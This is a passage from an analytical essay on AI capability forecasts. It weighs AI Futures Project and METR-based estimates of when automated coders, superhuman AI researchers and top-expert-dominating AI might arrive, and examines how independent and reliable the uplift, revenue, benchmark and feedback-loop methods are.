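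The doubling time depends even more on self-reports. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25 with a model released in September 2025 and at 4 with Mythos, released seven months later. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings of about two months each. Because Mythos was better than the company's trend predicted, the forecasters instead used the later date when the trend would have produced a model that good. This lengthens the gap from seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. The 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a different survey.

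The forecasters acknowledge that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this would not distort the trend unless the bias had grown. This is right if staff always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion, but they may exaggerate more as they become more impressed. Suppose that 1.25 was accurate but the true figure for Mythos was 2, which was Kokotajlo's own estimate in August of uplift at that time. Uplift minus 1 would then have doubled only twice in that year, or once every 6.3 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, which is between this figure and the one the surveys implied, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower than the surveys implied.

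A reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that no matter how much AI speeds up programmers, the speedup doesn't show that a company could do without them. If AI did 95% of the coding and people did the rest, the work might go 20 times as fast, but without the people, 5% of it wouldn't get done.

The AI Futures Model deals with this by assuming that the automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100% (105% by default). The AC arrives when the curve reaches 100%, which happens at a finite level of capability. AI Futures Project defends the assumption by arguing that AIs will eventually do every coding task better than people. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary, and in his own model automation approaches 100% without reaching it. The disagreement resembles the one about whether the horizon must become infinite. A threshold based on uplift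 is less sensitive, but only if a forecaster accepts that a high enough uplift marks full automation.

### Revenue, and how far the methods are independent

The third method in August used revenue. The forecasters fitted a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its models' score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year's progress at the August rate. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC, and used the curve to find the matching score.

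Revenue is easy to observe, but it measures coding ability less directly than uplift or horizons do. It also rises when a company uses more of its computing power to serve customers or raises its margins, even if its models stay the same. The forecasters used their judgement to allow for this. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected a slowdown and estimated current growth at five- to sevenfold a year.

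The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave quite similar dates for an AC. The agreement struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and it made him slightly more confident. He also compared the dates with a fourth estimate, in which an AC would arrive in mid-2027 if events continued at 75% of AI 2027's pace and in early 2028 if they continued at 60%.

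The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All three methods set a single quantity, the effective compute required for an AC. They share the rest of the model, including growth in compute and staff and the feedback from AI to research, so an error there would move all three dates together. The same person also supplied the inputs for each method. AI Futures Project admits that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. The fourth estimate isn't independent either, since horizons and coding uplift are among the measures the forecasters use to judge the pace.

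The forecasters' final dates, which include their own adjustments to the model, are a better guide to how much uncertainty remains. Lifland and colleagues published these dates for the AC in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

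These methods still leave the date uncertain. The medians are more than two years apart, and Lifland's 80% interval covers 43 years. Lifland made his forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### The November 2026 forecasts

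Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led the same forecasters to move their dates much earlier. This time Lifland and colleagues used six approaches to forecast the SAR, a later milestone than the AC.

| Approach | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, growing at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
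| AI's contribution to software research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027, on one condition |
| Staff's own estimates of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste approach is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, without speeding up, until AI has the judgement an SAR needs. The resulting date is July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the inputs.

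For the third row, the forecasters infer that each extra point of capability has recently added more to AI's usefulness in research than the point before, and they extend that trend. If the staff's estimates are accurate, the date is December 2027. If all the speedup from AI has come in the past year, the trend is steeper and the date is July.

The fourth row extends Anthropic's chart of how much of the company's work AI does at each level of independence. The last row assumes that the staff's reported speedup keeps growing exponentially. The forecasters think that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious, but that the staff's reports may be too optimistic. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating software progress without more computing power.

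Most of these dates fall between July 2027 and mid-2028, and only the filtered model gives a much earlier one. But the approaches share even more evidence than those of August did. At least four of the six take their main inputs from Anthropic's staff, its automation chart and METR's study of the company. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that much less public evidence supports the speedup of 1.7 than the faster rise in benchmark scores, for which METR published a chart. If experiment compute accounts for as much of that speedup as Tadepalli argues, AI's direct contribution was closer to 1.4, and filtering the runs at 1.7 keeps the wrong ones.

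*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a new benchmark, provides some evidence about research taste from outside Anthropic. It gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. The same coding agent ran every model's experiments, so the results depended on how well each model designed and interpreted them. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

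The apparently strong support for a date in 2027 depends on the choice of measure. When Sherburn used the models' final scores instead, there was no change in the trend, and performance doubled every 14.6 months. At that rate it would grow 1.8-fold in a year, compared with 16-fold on the first measure. The same models can produce both results if scores rise more and more slowly as a researcher runs more experiments, because a model that ends slightly ahead of an expert may then have reached the expert's final score with far less compute. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether saving compute or getting better final results matters more for an SAR. The benchmark also covers only part of research taste, because the models work on problems that someone else has chosen.

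The February date is also less reliable because, in August, the model assigned a very low probability to a 1.7-fold speedup by November. When evidence is that surprising, the model itself may be wrong, and keeping only the runs that match the evidence doesn't correct it.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the model's parameter values and its structure, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The first of their leading explanations concerns coding just before an AC. That would fit a change AI Futures Project made to the model in December 2025, when it cut the speedups it expected before full automation of coding. METR's estimate conflicts more directly with those lowered speedups than with the forecasters' assumptions about horizons.

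Others who accept that progress has sped up draw weaker conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down.

### From AI research to every other field

The November update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. For it to arrive by then, an SAR must come first, and AI must then advance from doing AI research to outperforming experts in every field. Even if an SAR in 2027 were 80% likely, the TED-AI forecast would imply a 44 to 81% chance that this second step follows by the end of that year.

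Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment contains no evidence about that second step. Many people with later forecasts already accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that this leads quickly to superintelligence, because AI would still have to gather data in fields where doing so is slow or difficult. An AI researcher can test a new training method on a computer within hours or days, but learning whether a drug prevents heart attacks means following patients for years. Faster progress at Anthropic gives people who hold this view no reason to change their minds.

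Mowshowitz expects the second step to be quick, because a company with an SAR can use it to build better AIs, which then build even better ones. Cotra calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the present acceleration compounds this way. Better learning algorithms might also reduce the data an AI needs in a new field by some unknown amount, which would partly answer the objection.

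The feedback loop may also be too weak. Davidson breaks it into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the evidence from Anthropic greatly strengthens the first link, and that the second is stronger than he had thought, despite possible compute bottlenecks, and the third slightly stronger. The speed-up would still be evidence for the loop if AI didn't cause it, because faster progress without much extra labour would mean that research effort is producing more than expected, which strengthens the third link.

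Kwa's equations show how much depends on the strength of these links. Once AI automates most tasks, and if staff and compute stay fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to:

S^(αv − β)

Progress accelerates only if αv is greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so software progress always slows down unless a company adds people or chips. But he leaves out superhuman research taste, which speeds up research further after the AC in the AI Futures Model and could reverse the result.

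Davidson thinks the evidence doesn't yet settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is. Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make AI progress two to three times as fast. At that pace, a step that would otherwise take ten years would take three to five, too long for TED-AI to follow an SAR within the same year.
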